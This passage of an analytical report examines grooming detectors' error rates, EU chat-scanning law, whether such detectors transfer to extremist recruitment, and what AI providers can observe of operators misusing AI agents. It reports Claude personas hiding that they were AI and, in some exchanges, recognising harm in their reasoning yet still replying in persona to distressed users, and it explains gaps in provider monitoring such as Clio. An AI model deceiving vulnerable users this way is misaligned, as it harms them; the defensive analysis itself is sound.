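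The Commission also cites a review of research in which machine learning detected grooming with up to 92% accuracy. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct, so on a service where one conversation in 10,000 is grooming, a program that never raises an alert is 99.99% accurate.

### From reports to police cases

Some of the suspected grooming that companies detect reaches the police through the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that forwards such reports to other countries. Its grooming reports concerning the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024. More grooming, more detection and a greater readiness to report could all have contributed, and the count doesn't show how many reports were correct.

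*Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) reports that the UK's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from NCMEC in 2021 and referred 20,038 of them (19%) to local police forces, where they started or contributed to investigations. Some of the others were incomplete or turned out not to concern child abuse. Levy and Robinson were technical directors at the National Cyber Security Centre and the intelligence agency GCHQ, but they were not stating government policy.

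Between 2022 and 2024, reports to Danish police rose from 7,556 to 10,918, while the cases police opened fell from 2,474 to 2,097. That was a drop from 33% of reports to 19%.

The other 81% were not necessarily false positives. Swedish authorities told the Commission that several reports can concern the same user and lead to a single police report, and that some describe conduct that is not a crime in Sweden. A correct report may also contain too little information to identify anyone. The figures also cover all online child sexual abuse, including images, so they can't provide an error rate for grooming detectors.

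A detector can also correctly identify abuse material but flag someone who is not a predator. Levy and Robinson think many of the 29.4 million reports that NCMEC received worldwide in 2021 arose when people without a sexual interest in children passed on an abuse image in disgust or as a misguided joke. Filtering removes such reports before they reach the National Crime Agency.

### What a false alarm costs

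The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. Vogt and colleagues recommend that services send flagged chats to trained professionals, who would decide whether to stop the conversation, notify someone or inform the police. Suppose SCoRL monitors the million conversations from the earlier example, and reviewers uphold 90% of the correct alerts but only 1% of the false ones. About 89 grooming conversations and 48 innocent ones would then go to the police, so review would raise precision from 2% to 65%.

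To reach that result, reviewers would have to read about 4,870 conversations, nearly all of them innocent. Too many early alerts could overwhelm them. Review also does much more to prevent wrongful reports than to protect privacy, because each false alarm would still expose someone's private messages to a stranger.

A service can also use milder measures when the evidence is weaker. Levy and Robinson give the example of a new account that contacts many apparent children and is mostly rejected, which could be the start of grooming but could equally be spam. Closing the account quickly may prevent harm without the service having to decide which it was, and if the closure is a mistake, the user loses only a new account. The same evidence would not justify surveillance or an arrest. Levy and Robinson argue that police could do little with an AI's suspicion if it came without an explanation or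 the content of the messages.

The mildest response is a private warning. In one of Levy and Robinson's proposals, a language model on the user's phone looks for signs of grooming, warns the possible victim and encourages them to report the conversation to a moderator. The provider sees the messages only if the user reports them. A false alarm then causes a moment of worry rather than an investigation, although Levy and Robinson acknowledge that how it affects the relationship between the two people needs more research.

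Vogt and colleagues see further difficulties when the user is a child:

- A warning shown only to the child protects the child's privacy, but it has to be worded carefully so as not to cause trauma, and leaves the child to decide what to do.
- A warning sent to the parents brings in an adult, but parents are not trained moderators. Some may go straight to the police, and a false alarm could leave an innocent person with a lasting stigma.
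- Either kind may give a child false confidence. If the app usually warns about danger, its silence can seem to mean that a chat is safe.

Another suggestion is to let users switch off alerts for contacts they trust. This would prevent many false alarms about friends and relatives, but a groomer works to become a trusted contact, so a child might switch off alerts for the groomer.

Warnings also become less effective when they are usually wrong. With SCoRL's error rate and the illustrative base rate, 49 of every 50 warnings would be about an innocent chat partner. That could be acceptable for a general safety reminder, but not for a message that calls a particular friend a suspected abuser.

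### Privacy and the EU's temporary law

EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, objects to scanning partly because of false positives. It warned that a proposed permanent EU law could leave a large part of the population "wrongly implicated in child abuse and reported to law enforcement", and singled out grooming detection for its high error rates (EDRi, 2023).

At SCoRL's error rate on PANC, someone who had 100 short conversations a year would have about a 38% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors were independent. Being flagged could therefore become common. Being reported to the police would remain rare if competent reviewers checked every flag, but the published data don't show how often reviewers are wrong. Yubo's appeals provide limited evidence about reviewer error. In 2023, Yubo suspended 7,720 EU accounts over child safety, received 1,159 complaints and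 restored about 50 accounts. In 2024, it received 31 complaints and restored none. The Commission could draw no conclusions from such numbers because companies had not explained why they reinstated accounts.

EDRi also objects to the monitoring itself, which it regards as mass surveillance of people who believe they are communicating privately. A lower error rate would not address this objection. Levy and Robinson propose keeping the analysis on the phone and letting the user decide whether anyone else sees the messages. This addresses much of the objection when the software only warns its own user, but the model still processes every message, including those the other person wrote. Federated learning, which Chehbouni and colleagues tested for grooming detection, protects the messages used for training but does not help people the finished model wrongly flags.

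EU law normally protects the confidentiality of private messages. Regulation 2021/1232 made a temporary exception that let messaging and email services voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse, including grooming. Companies that scanned had to use technology that kept errors as low as possible, provide human oversight, and report their error rates each year.

The Commission found the resulting data insufficient to determine definitively whether the exception was proportionate. It nevertheless saw no indication that the exception was disproportionate, and pointed to the thousands of children identified during the period. In his *Chat control evaluation report*, Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against message scanning, calls it "legally and ethically reckless" to make the exception permanent on such evidence. Breyer is right that missing data can't show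 the scanning to be proportionate, but they can't show it to be disproportionate either. Many of the gaps in the Commission's report are in figures national governments failed to supply.

The exception lapsed on 3 April 2026. According to the Cyprus News Agency, Parliament had rejected an extension on 26 March, and the Council, which represents the member states, then sent the proposal back for a second reading. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 2nd reading* (2026) records that on 9 July, 314 members voted to reject the Council's position and 276 voted against rejection. The vote fell short because rejection at a second reading requires a majority of all members, not only of those voting. Parliament instead amended the text to exclude communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied".

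CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* reports that the rules again cover grooming and run until 3 April 2028, while negotiations on a permanent law continue. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) shows that the member states completed the adoption of the regulation on 23 July. France agreed so that reporting could resume, but called the wording of the encryption exclusion very broad. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) lists WhatsApp and Signal among the exempt apps.

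The renewed exception applies only to child sexual abuse. A service would need a different legal basis to scan private messages in the EU for scammers or extremist recruiters.

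## Whether grooming detection transfers to extremist recruitment

A detector trained on child grooming would probably miss most extremist recruitment. Groomers and recruiters both build trust, encourage secrecy, isolate people and gradually raise their demands. But existing grooming detectors were trained on sexual conversations between an adult and a supposed child, and many recruitment chats involve neither sexual content nor a child. The evidence is indirect so far, because a search found no published study that tested a grooming detector on extremist recruitment chats, though one may exist.

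### Grooming for violence

In *Grooming for Violence*, Kowert and Kilmer (2024) use the title phrase to mean deliberately building a relationship with someone to draw them into violence or support for it. They write mainly about online games, where players meet many strangers in team matches and can keep playing with the ones they like. A recruiter can approach several players this way and drop those who don't respond. Isolation, bullying, weak family ties and low self-esteem make people more vulnerable to both sexual grooming and grooming for violence. A belief that one's own group is superior or under threat is a risk factor for violent extremism, but no research links it to sexual grooming.

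*Grooming for terror* (Krasenberg and Wouterse, 2019) gives a more detailed sequence, based on a meeting of health and social care specialists in the EU's Radicalisation Awareness Network. A recruiter surveys a setting such as a youth club or mosque, picks out people who seem isolated or at a breaking point, and talks to them about shared interests. After introducing the ideology, the recruiter invites the person to talks and dinners, gives them a lot of approval, turns them against family and friends, and sets small tasks that prepare them for larger ones.

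Recruiters in this sequence screen for receptivity by leaving alone people who are too critical or already know the ideology well. A colleague who seems better suited to a particular person may make the approach instead, which is close to a handoff. But Krasenberg and Wouterse deliberately leave out online recruitment, so their paper is better evidence of what recruiters try to achieve than of what they would type.

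| Stage | Child grooming | Extremist recruitment | What a detector could reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | An adult looks for a child | A recruiter looks for a receptive person of any age | Little, if it relies on signs of a child |
| Rapport | Compliments and everyday talk | The same, often with a shared belief or grievance | Much, but friends talk this way too |
| Isolation | Secrecy from parents | Secrecy, and distrust of family, friends and outside news | Signs of secrecy and hostility to family |
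| Testing of commitment | Sexual questions, requests for pictures | Small tasks, study, help with propaganda | The gradual escalation, but few of the words |
| Private channel | A move to a private chat | A move to a private or encrypted chat | The move itself, which is common in ordinary chats |
| Final request | Sexual images, acts or a meeting | Joining, supporting or acting for a group | Little, apart from plans to meet |

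The order of the stages can vary. In Krasenberg and Wouterse's sequence, the recruiter and the target exchange contact details at the end of the ideological pitch, before the isolation begins. A platform that hosted only the first contact might therefore see the pitch but miss the secrecy and isolation, which are the most promising signs that grooming and recruitment share.

The final requests in grooming and extremist recruitment also differ in legality. A sexual request from an adult to a child is illegal regardless of how it is worded. An invitation to a lecture, a study group or a demonstration is usually lawful, and even the action in the last stage of Krasenberg and Wouterse's sequence may be "either violent or non-violent".

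These differences would affect the two detectors tested on PANC differently. SCoRL reacts mainly to escalation, which in its training data is largely sexual, so it might miss a recruiter who moves from small talk to grievances to calls for violence. The two-tier detector might react to a recruiter's lavish praise, as it seems to react to affectionate talk between couples.

Transfer is most plausible where sexual and extremist exploitation occur together. *Radicalisation in Coercive Online Communities* describes "Com networks", decentralised online communities that combine sexual exploitation, misogyny, violence and extremism. Vale (2025), in *Exploited for the Cause?*, discusses a 14-year-old British girl who faced six terrorism charges over purely online activity. The prosecution ended after the authorities accepted that an American man had recruited her online for sexual exploitation and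 radicalisation. A grooming detector might well have flagged their messages because of the sexual content. That would have helped protect the girl, but it would be weak evidence that the detector could recognise an extremist recruiter.

### Where the comparison fails

Sophie Hallett, a social scientist at Cardiff University, argues that the grooming model is too narrow even for child sexual exploitation. She warns that professionals miss some cases because they increasingly link exploitation with grooming (Medical Xpress, *Not all sexually abused and exploited children are groomed*, 2017).

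The same problem is probably larger in extremism, where many people need no recruiter. Vale reports that 59 children have been convicted of terrorism offences in the UK since 2016, and that the vast majority of children's offences involve downloading propaganda. A child may do that at a recruiter's urging or alone. A platform that relied on detecting recruiters would miss a child who acted alone, because there would be no recruitment conversation to find.

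Vale interviewed 30 experts in counter-terrorism, exploitation and related fields. Most agreed that online recruitment of children into terrorism could count as criminal exploitation, but they carefully distinguished it from voluntary involvement. The experts disagreed about whether exploitation requires an identifiable recruiter, and some thought it could be "faceless". An AI agent would make this dispute harder to resolve, because the operator who wrote its instructions might never have communicated with the child.

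Researchers have also challenged the concept of radicalisation itself. An article from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, draws on a 12-country project whose critique of the concept came from following how young people navigated Islamist and extreme-right settings. If people take different paths through the same setting, their presence in it is a poor label for training a detector.

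### How well detectors transfer between grooming datasets

It is worth checking how well a grooming detector works on grooming chats from another source before asking whether it works on extremists. In *Enhanced Online Grooming Detection Employing Context Determination and Message-Level Analysis*, Street, Ihianle and colleagues (2024) added a step called "context determination", which decides whether an adult and a child are talking to each other. They found that this step made detection more robust across datasets. It also let them trade false alarms against missed cases to suit a particular platform or team of reviewers.

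The step that helped depends on finding adult-child pairs, the feature of grooming least likely to carry over to extremist recruitment. There is no such pair when the recruiter and target are both adults. If the target is a teenager, the step could identify the pair but not distinguish a recruiter from, for example, a football coach.

Street, Ihianle and Lotfi, in *Developing an extended online grooming dataset*, then tried context determination on a newer dataset, Discord PJ. On a message-level measure of correct detections, it did better than on the original data. For whole transcripts, however, F1 was 0.11 to 0.18 lower than on PAN12, a drop that would lower an F1 of 0.90 to between 0.72 and 0.79. Both datasets concern the same crime, so moving to a different one, with different vocabulary and often different ages, would probably reduce F1 further.

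Chats with decoys may also not resemble chats with real children. *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz, 2025) compared conversations that offenders had with real victims, with volunteer decoys and with police officers. Human annotators marked twelve strategies, including secrecy, personal compliments, negative comments about family and "checking willingness", which is close to receptivity screening. Each strategy counted as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the risk score was their sum. The team trained a small language model, SBERT, to predict that score from three consecutive messages.

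The model was least accurate in the highest-risk passages, where its mean squared error was 9.1 for real victims, 7.8 for decoys and 6.6 for police. An error of 9.1 corresponds to a typical miss of about three strategies. Bihani and colleagues read the failures and found manipulation that was indirect and not sexually explicit, which is how an extremist recruiter may write throughout.

The study is weaker evidence than it first appears about whether a model trained on decoys' chats would work on victims' chats. Bihani and colleagues trained and tested a separate model on each group, so they never tested that transfer. Across all risk levels, the error was slightly lower for victims (3.4) than for police (3.6), though higher than for decoys (3.2). Every conversation involved an offender, so the study provides no false positive rate.

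A companion study, *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (2025), found that the share of coded language differed between the groups and that the models' performance varied with it. Extremist movements have their own coded language, which a grooming detector has not been trained on. Grooming datasets are also predominantly English, which reduces accuracy in other languages and cultures, as An and colleagues note in their review of grooming research.

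These results suggest that detectors often learn surface features of their training material. In a test by Gressel and colleagues, Llama Guard similarly caught nearly all the tax scams but missed romance baiting.

### Detectors built for extremist recruitment

*Contagion dynamics of extremist propaganda in social networks* (2017) credits Scanlon and Gerber with the first method for detecting online recruitment by extremists, in 2014. Scanlon's master's thesis, *Automatic Detection and Forecasting of Violent Extremist Cyber-Recruitment* (2014), which Gerber supervised, also covers forecasting recruitment activity.

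Scanlon and Gerber used posts from the English-language part of Ansar AlJihad, an invitation-only jihadist forum. Two judges independently labelled 192 posts and agreed on 93% of them (0.70 after correcting for chance). One judge then labelled another 100. About 13% of the 292 posts, or roughly 38, were attempts to recruit, radicalise or persuade someone to aid a violent movement.

The detector counted word stems, ignoring their order, and gave more weight to stems that appeared in few posts. Scanlon and Gerber compared five kinds of classifier by splitting the posts into ten parts and testing on each part after training on the other nine. The best was a support vector machine, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.89. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen recruitment post a higher score than a randomly chosen other post, so random guessing would give an AUC of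 0.5. A naive Bayes model, which treats each word as independent evidence, had an AUC of 0.63.

With only about 38 recruitment posts, chance alone leaves the best result uncertain, from roughly 0.82 to 0.96. AUC also combines all possible alert thresholds, so it doesn't give a false positive rate. A rough conversion is possible by assuming that the scores of both kinds of post follow bell curves of equal width:

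| Recruitment posts caught | Estimated false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 19% |
| 28% | 1% |

At the 80% setting, about 39% of alerts would be correct on this forum, where 13% of posts were recruitment. If one post in 10,000 were recruitment, only about 1 alert in 2,300 would be correct. The detector could help an analyst who already had reason to read the forum, but it would be useless for searching a general social network.

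It may not have learned much about recruitment either. Scanlon and Gerber examined a logistic regression model that did nearly as well as the winner. Its most heavily weighted words included terms about conflicts in Nigeria and Somalia, along with "jihad" and "allah", and none of the top ten clearly indicated recruitment. "Recruit" and "join" were so common across the forum that they probably did little to distinguish recruitment posts from the rest. Scanlon and Gerber expected lower scores on posts from another period, when people would be discussing other conflicts.

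The posts also averaged 246 words and addressed readers who had already obtained an invitation to a jihadist forum. An AI first-stage recruiter would instead write short private messages to strangers and might not mention jihad for weeks.

Later researchers had more data, but most of their work was less directly about recruitment. *Detection of Violent Extremists in Social Media* (2019) mentions one follow-up that applied the 2014 classifier to the same forum. The paper's own detector classifies Twitter users as extremist or not by their handle, profile and content. *Automatic Detection of Online Jihadist Hate Speech* (De Smedt, De Pauw and Van Ostaeyen, 2018) reports more than 80% accuracy for a system trained on 45,000 Twitter messages. If the system were 80% accurate on both jihadist and non-jihadist messages, it would wrongly flag one in five non-jihadist messages.

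*Using KNN and SVM Based One-Class Classifier for Detecting Online Radicalization* also deals with single tweets, then limited to 140 characters. *Assessing Large Language Models for Online Extremism Research* (2024) divides the field into large-scale analysis of radicalisation, detection of extremist content and accounts, and prediction of who will adopt or interact with extremist material. A recruiter's private conversation with a stranger fits none of these well. A detector of extremist accounts might find the recruiter, but only if the recruiter said something extremist.

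### Missing conversations and different ideologies

There seems to be no public archive of extremist recruitment chats comparable to the Perverted Justice chats. Experts told Vale that recruiters' use of encrypted and anonymous platforms hampers the police, and it must hamper researchers at least as much. Kowert and Kilmer add that children may not recognise what is happening, or may fear the consequences of reporting it. An adult who has come to believe in the cause has even less reason to hand over the messages.

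Researchers who can get conversations still have to decide which ones count as recruitment. Krasenberg and Wouterse describe many recruiters as sincere believers who groom others without consciously manipulating them, often after someone groomed them the same way. An annotator would struggle to tell such a recruiter from a devout friend. With an AI agent, the operator's instructions could establish intent, but an annotator with only the chat would not have them.

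Regulation gives companies less reason to test whether grooming detectors work on extremist recruitment. Vale reports that in 2024 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, rejected Jonathan Hall's recommendation to extend some protections against child sexual abuse to terrorism, though it acknowledged that the change might reduce radicalisation in some cases. A digital safety expert told Vale that the UK's Online Safety Act leads platforms to treat each harm separately, which makes a team working on grooming less likely to try its detector on recruitment.

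Even a good collection from one movement might be little help with another. VOX-Pol describes jihadist supporters who disguised leaders' portraits as landscapes, or generated pictures of luxurious rooms with propaganda playing on a television. Extreme-right users put a killer's number of victims on an otherwise banal meme. These examples are images, but the word list from Ansar AlJihad suggests that text detectors have the same problem, because a model that has learned to associate Somalia with recruitment will not recognise a neo-Nazi recruiter.

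Allysa Czerwinsky and Stuart Macdonald, writing for VOX-Pol in October 2026, argue that a generic category such as "violent extremist content" hides these differences. They add that AI-generated extremist material often stays below the threshold for moderation. Many existing rules cover obvious names and slogans, or a narrow set of harms such as weapons, attack planning and explicit propaganda.

Small talk from a first-stage recruiter would be further below that threshold than any meme. A platform that used its moderators' past decisions as training labels would therefore label most early recruitment chats as innocent and train its detector to ignore them.

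### The Elevate benchmark

Elevate, a new benchmark from the Christchurch Call Foundation, tests how chatbots respond to someone who may be moving towards violence. The foundation supports commitments that governments and technology companies made after a terrorist livestreamed his attack on two New Zealand mosques in 2019. Windeler and Rice explain the method in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* The team writes opening messages that a vulnerable person might send, and experts check that the messages are realistic. A simulated user then talks with the chatbot, and judges score its replies.

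In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviewed Rice about the test, which covered 11 chatbots. In some scenarios the user looks for information, and the chatbot should recognise when to refuse or give only a partial answer. In others the user expresses a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid making the user's views more extreme. A chatbot fails a scenario if a majority of judges decide that it failed. The team did not require unanimity because experts disagree about where harm begins at this early stage.

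Elevate therefore measures how a chatbot itself behaves towards a vulnerable user. The test includes no recruiter, and no detector has to identify one, so the results give no true or false positive rates for detecting recruiters. An AI recruiter that spent a week asking about work and family could pass, because it would not have endorsed violence or escalated a grievance.

ISD's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026) has a similar purpose. It assesses chatbots' replies on antisemitism, misogyny and anti-migrant hate, across phases that run from priming a user for extremism to escalating their behaviour. Both projects could still contribute to a recruiter test. Elevate's simulated users could play the people an AI recruiter contacts. The disagreement among its judges suggests that labels for early recruitment will be contested too.

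### Errors on lawful politics and religion

Like extremist recruiters, campaigners, missionaries and trade unionists approach strangers, look for shared concerns, invite those who are interested to meetings and gradually ask for more commitment. Sexual grooming of a child has no lawful counterpart. A detector that had learned the general pattern of recruitment would therefore be most likely to wrongly flag people exercising political or religious freedom.

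Scanlon and Gerber warned that someone could misuse a recruitment classifier against peaceful protesters or radical but law-abiding religious groups, which might resemble a violent organisation in everything except violence. They tried to limit this risk by defining their target as recruitment to violent groups. That definition guided the judges, but a classifier that gives weight to the word "allah" can still wrongly flag ordinary Muslims.

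A low average error rate can hide such mistakes. Suppose a service has a million innocent conversations, and 20,000 of them involve political campaigning or religious outreach. A detector that flags 10% of those and 0.3% of the rest produces 4,940 false alarms. Its overall false positive rate is 0.49%, about the same as SCoRL's on PANC. But the political and religious conversations, which make up 2% of the total, account for 40% of the false alarms.

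Even a perfect detector of radical views would be wrong most of the time if a platform treated its alerts as warnings of violence. In *Faces of radicalism*, which compares the social media profiles of violent and non-violent radicals, Wolfowicz, Perry and colleagues (2021) note that only a small percentage of radicals become terrorists.

The consequences also reach people who were not flagged. If members of a religious minority learn that ordinary expressions of faith attract attention, some may stop using them online or avoid inviting others to worship. Kowert and Kilmer caution that overgeneralising from small studies can lead to detection that disproportionately and inaccurately targets marginalised groups. A private warning would do less damage than a report to the police, but a message calling a mosque's youth worker a possible terrorist recruiter could still end their work.

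### A test that would settle the question

A convincing test would need at least 200 complete recruitment conversations from several ideologies, with both adults and children as targets, and including people whom recruiters dropped. Police files, former recruits and undercover operations could supply them. Researchers should report results separately for each source, because Bihani and colleagues found differences between victims, decoys and police. No confirmed case of an extremist group using an AI agent in this way is available, so the AI-written conversations would have to be simulations, also reported separately.

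The innocent conversations matter just as much, and they should include the people whom a detector is most likely to confuse with recruiters.

| Innocent conversations | What a high error rate would indicate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chats between strangers | The detector reacts to friendliness or personal questions |
| Party canvassing and protest organising | It reacts to political persuasion |
| Religious outreach and study groups | It reacts to religious language or invitations |
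| Discussion of radical but lawful views | It reacts to ideology without recruitment |
| Sales and volunteer recruitment | It reacts to screening and referral to a colleague |

These conversations should match the recruitment chats in length, language, period and type of platform. Otherwise the detector could succeed by identifying a text's source, as may have happened with PANC. The researchers should also remove messages added by police or moderators, because these would reveal the correct label.

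Before anyone opens the test data, the researchers should fix the alert threshold and the highest acceptable false positive rate, for example 0.1% of conversations. The detector should meet that limit in every innocent group, not just on average. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate in a group is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 conversations if the detector raised no false alarms there, and about 6,300 if it raised two. That is far more than the number of recruitment chats, but lawful conversations should be easier to obtain with consent.

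The main test would run an existing grooming detector, unchanged, on recruitment conversations and measure the share it flags before the move to another channel or the first open call for violence, whichever comes first. With 200 conversations, a detection rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The researchers should also report the rate without conversations that contain sexual content, because success on those alone would show only that the detector still recognises sexual grooming.

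A grooming detector might fail on extremist recruitment without retraining but still be a useful starting point for a new detector. To test this, researchers could train two copies of the same model on a small set of extremist chats, after first training one copy on grooming data. If that copy caught clearly more recruiters at the same false positive rate, some of what it learned about grooming would have transferred. Researchers could then leave one ideology out of the training data and test the model on it, which would show whether the model had learned how recruiters behave or only what particular movements talk about.

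Even if a grooming detector passed a test on extremist recruitment, that would justify only limited use. If one conversation in 10,000 were recruitment and the detector caught half of such conversations with a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 1 alert in 21 would be correct.

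## What model providers can see in a deployment

A model provider can read the operator's instructions and compare all of the agent's conversations, so in principle it is well placed to recognise a first-stage recruiter. In the published cases, though, much of the clearest evidence came from other work operators did with the same AI service, such as writing reports for their supervisors. When companies say how a scam investigation began, the lead usually came from outside the company. OpenAI's and Anthropic's case reports don't include a detection rate or a false positive rate for recruitment funnels.

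### From the system prompt to the account

The system prompt is the most direct evidence, because the operator has to tell the agent what to do. In the invented case, it might contain a false name and life story, an order never to admit being an AI, questions to ask about work and savings, and a rule for deciding whom to invite to the messaging app.

Some operators state their purpose outright. Anthropic banned an account that ran an AI persona called "Deadshot", whose setup file described its mission as dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. The file applied to hundreds of sessions and named senior United Arab Emirates officials as the intended recipients of the work.

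A prompt can contain suspicious rules and still look ordinary. The Chinese dating-app studio told its Claude personas never to disclose that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move through a fixed sequence of conversational stages. Anthropic says the prompt read like one for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and that no exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money. The studio deceived users largely by advertising the apps as fully human, and a provider doesn't receive its customers' adverts.

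The conversations show how people respond and sometimes how the model interprets the situation. In a few of the dating-app exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer, but still replied in persona. Some of these users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. A provider could search this reasoning for similar remarks, but the search would probably miss most conversations in a deployment like this one.

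When humans do the chatting, their translation requests can reveal the scam to the provider. In the "Wrong Number" scam, OpenAI saw users alternate between translating an incoming message into Chinese and translating a reply back. Another scam, also probably from Cambodia, invited people to WhatsApp groups where half a dozen supposed investors discussed their trades. According to OpenAI, the scammers had translated the whole discussion from Chinese in a single block, which the provider could see but targets could not.

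An agent that sends messages or updates customer records needs access to outside software. If the model operates that software directly, the provider receives a description of each tool and every request to use it. A request to mark someone as promising and alert a colleague would be good evidence of a handoff. If the operator's program sends the messages and updates the records instead, the provider sees only the text the model receives and writes.

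Providers can also learn about these tools while an operator is building them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social networks.

Providers can see account details before the first conversation. In October 2024 Anthropic automatically banned two of four accounts that a North Korean group had just created, and the group abandoned the other two without sending a prompt. The group had used internet addresses and domains that security researchers had already reported. This kind of check works against known actors, but a new operator with an ordinary account would pass it.

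Patterns across conversations are the best evidence for detecting a funnel, but in the invented example, the provider can't easily tell whether the agent dropped the person or the person lost interest in each of the 360 abandoned chats. Either way, the operator's software stops sending requests to the model. A high dropout rate is therefore weak evidence by itself. It would be stronger evidence if the people who dropped out were consistently the ones who had said they had no savings.

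| Signal | What it can show | Lawful use that looks the same | Published case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona and concealment in the system prompt | The agent has a false identity | Companion app or role-play game | Dating apps, though the prompt looked ordinary |
| Purpose in the system prompt | What the operator wants | Political consultancy | "Deadshot" |
| Qualifying questions and rules for passing people on | Whom the operator wants and where they go | Sales or job screening | None known |
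| Conversation content | Questions, replies and translations | Translation or customer service | "Wrong Number" |
| Connected tools | Where messages go and how the operator sorts people | Sales or social-media software | Influence operation in June 2026, from its coding requests |
| Account details | Payment, location and links to known actors | Company with remote staff | North Korean accounts |
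| Patterns across conversations | Repeated questions, many dropouts, one destination | Marketing campaign | "Wrong Number", from repeated company names |
| Office work | Targets, staff and expected income | Call centre | Date Bait |

The "None known" entry concerns the signal closest to receptivity screening.

### Why office work can reveal more than the chats

A recruiter hides the purpose of its messages from the target, but a report to a supervisor usually has to state it. OpenAI could learn far more from Date Bait's daily reports, which included estimates of each victim's final payment, than from the receptionist's flirting. The staff also used ChatGPT to translate for supervisors and to get help connecting OpenAI's API to their own systems.

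Other scam centres used ChatGPT to run the workplace. OpenAI reported in 2025 that one in Myanmar used it to draw up schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage accounts. Some operators also asked about the criminal penalties for online scams. The Cambodian network that OpenAI disrupted in 2026 kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines. These records are stronger evidence of a scam centre than desk assignments are, because few lawful call centres fine workers who also owe them money.

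An operator's office work can even expose activity carried out without the provider's model. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The user also had it edit status reports. From these reports, which a search for campaign messages alone would have missed, OpenAI concluded that the campaign had probably gone ahead without ChatGPT.

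Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) summarises a similar case in Latin America. The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content.

GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) contains the example closest to recruitment. It quotes apparent marketing material, written with OpenAI's models, in which an operation advertised social engineering "designed to recruit intelligence sources". OpenAI said the claim matched the operation's online activity.

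Sellers may exaggerate such claims. The format of a document is also a poor guide to its purpose. Date Bait's weekly report listed prospects, the person responsible for each and the expected sale, as a lawful sales team's would. The report's content, including a "kill" value for each target, revealed its purpose.

### What started the investigations

Evidence that looks decisive in a finished case report may not have led investigators to the operation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and publicly available information. The company's investigators review the activity only after they receive a lead, and then work out who is behind it where they can.

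| Case | Reported by | What started it | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong Number" | OpenAI | Apparently a scam text sent to an OpenAI investigator | The same supposed employers in many conversations |
| Cambodian scam network, 2026 | OpenAI | A lead from WhatsApp | Several kinds of scam and signs of forced labour |
| Romance-scam bot on Telegram | Anthropic | A lead from an independent researcher | A service offering several AI models |
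| Impersonation of an Iranian activist | Anthropic | An internal investigation, with no further detail | A shared AI agent and profiles of people in Iran |
| Date Bait | OpenAI | Not stated | Status reports, translations and API work |
| Dating apps | Anthropic | Not stated | More than 4,700 AI personas |

In the first three cases, the lead came from outside the provider's own records. For Date Bait and the dating apps, where AI held conversations by itself, neither company says what triggered detection. Investigators may have found these operations through the chats, or they may have read the chats only after a tip.

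A small lead can uncover a much larger operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the company banned accounts that promoted a supposed expert institute. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* quotes OpenAI as saying that the inquiry began with AI-generated social media posts. The inquiry led to a website of copied and misattributed academic work, which OpenAI's models had not written.

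### Grouping conversations with Clio

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company looks for patterns of behaviour rather than judging each request alone, because many requests from malicious users fall into a "gray zone". A request to translate a text or build a website, for example, could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. To find patterns in millions of conversations, a provider needs software that can group them.

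Anthropic's best-known tool for this is Clio, which summarises how people use its models while trying to protect their privacy. *Clio* (2024) introduced the method, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from its results, describes four main stages:

1. A language model extracts short descriptions from each conversation, such as the task the user wants done, and leaves out personal details.
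2. A second model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the conversations into groups. It assigns each one to the nearest of a set of centre points, moves each point to the middle of its group, and repeats.
3. A third model summarises each group. Clio also arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can go from "writing assistance" down to help with writing a dark comedy.
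4. A fourth model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, where 1 means that it contains direct identifiers such as names.

Clio can reveal uses that nobody thought to search for, but its design isn't very well suited to detecting a recruitment funnel. It would probably describe the invented agent's 400 conversations as friendly small talk and group them with thousands of chats from companion apps. Clio also removes personal details, which could include the name of the account to which the agent sent all 40 promising people.

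Clio also discards groups with few conversations (fewer than 50, for example) or few users. The 400 conversations would pass the first test, but Clio would still discard them if they formed their own group and it counted the operator as a single user.

Anthropic's investigators may use different settings. In August 2025, Anthropic credited Clio with discovering a Russian-speaking malware developer, so its staff could evidently somehow trace a pattern to a particular user. Clio can therefore help with an investigation, but malware code is much more distinctive than small talk.

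Anthropic has described detection methods tailored to operations it has already found. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, always in batches of 15 headlines, three articles and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic banned him and, expecting him to return, built detection around his habits. This approach can catch an operator who comes back, but the provider must first find the operation by other means.

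The system that OpenAI previewed for its zero-retention customers also aims to connect separate interactions.

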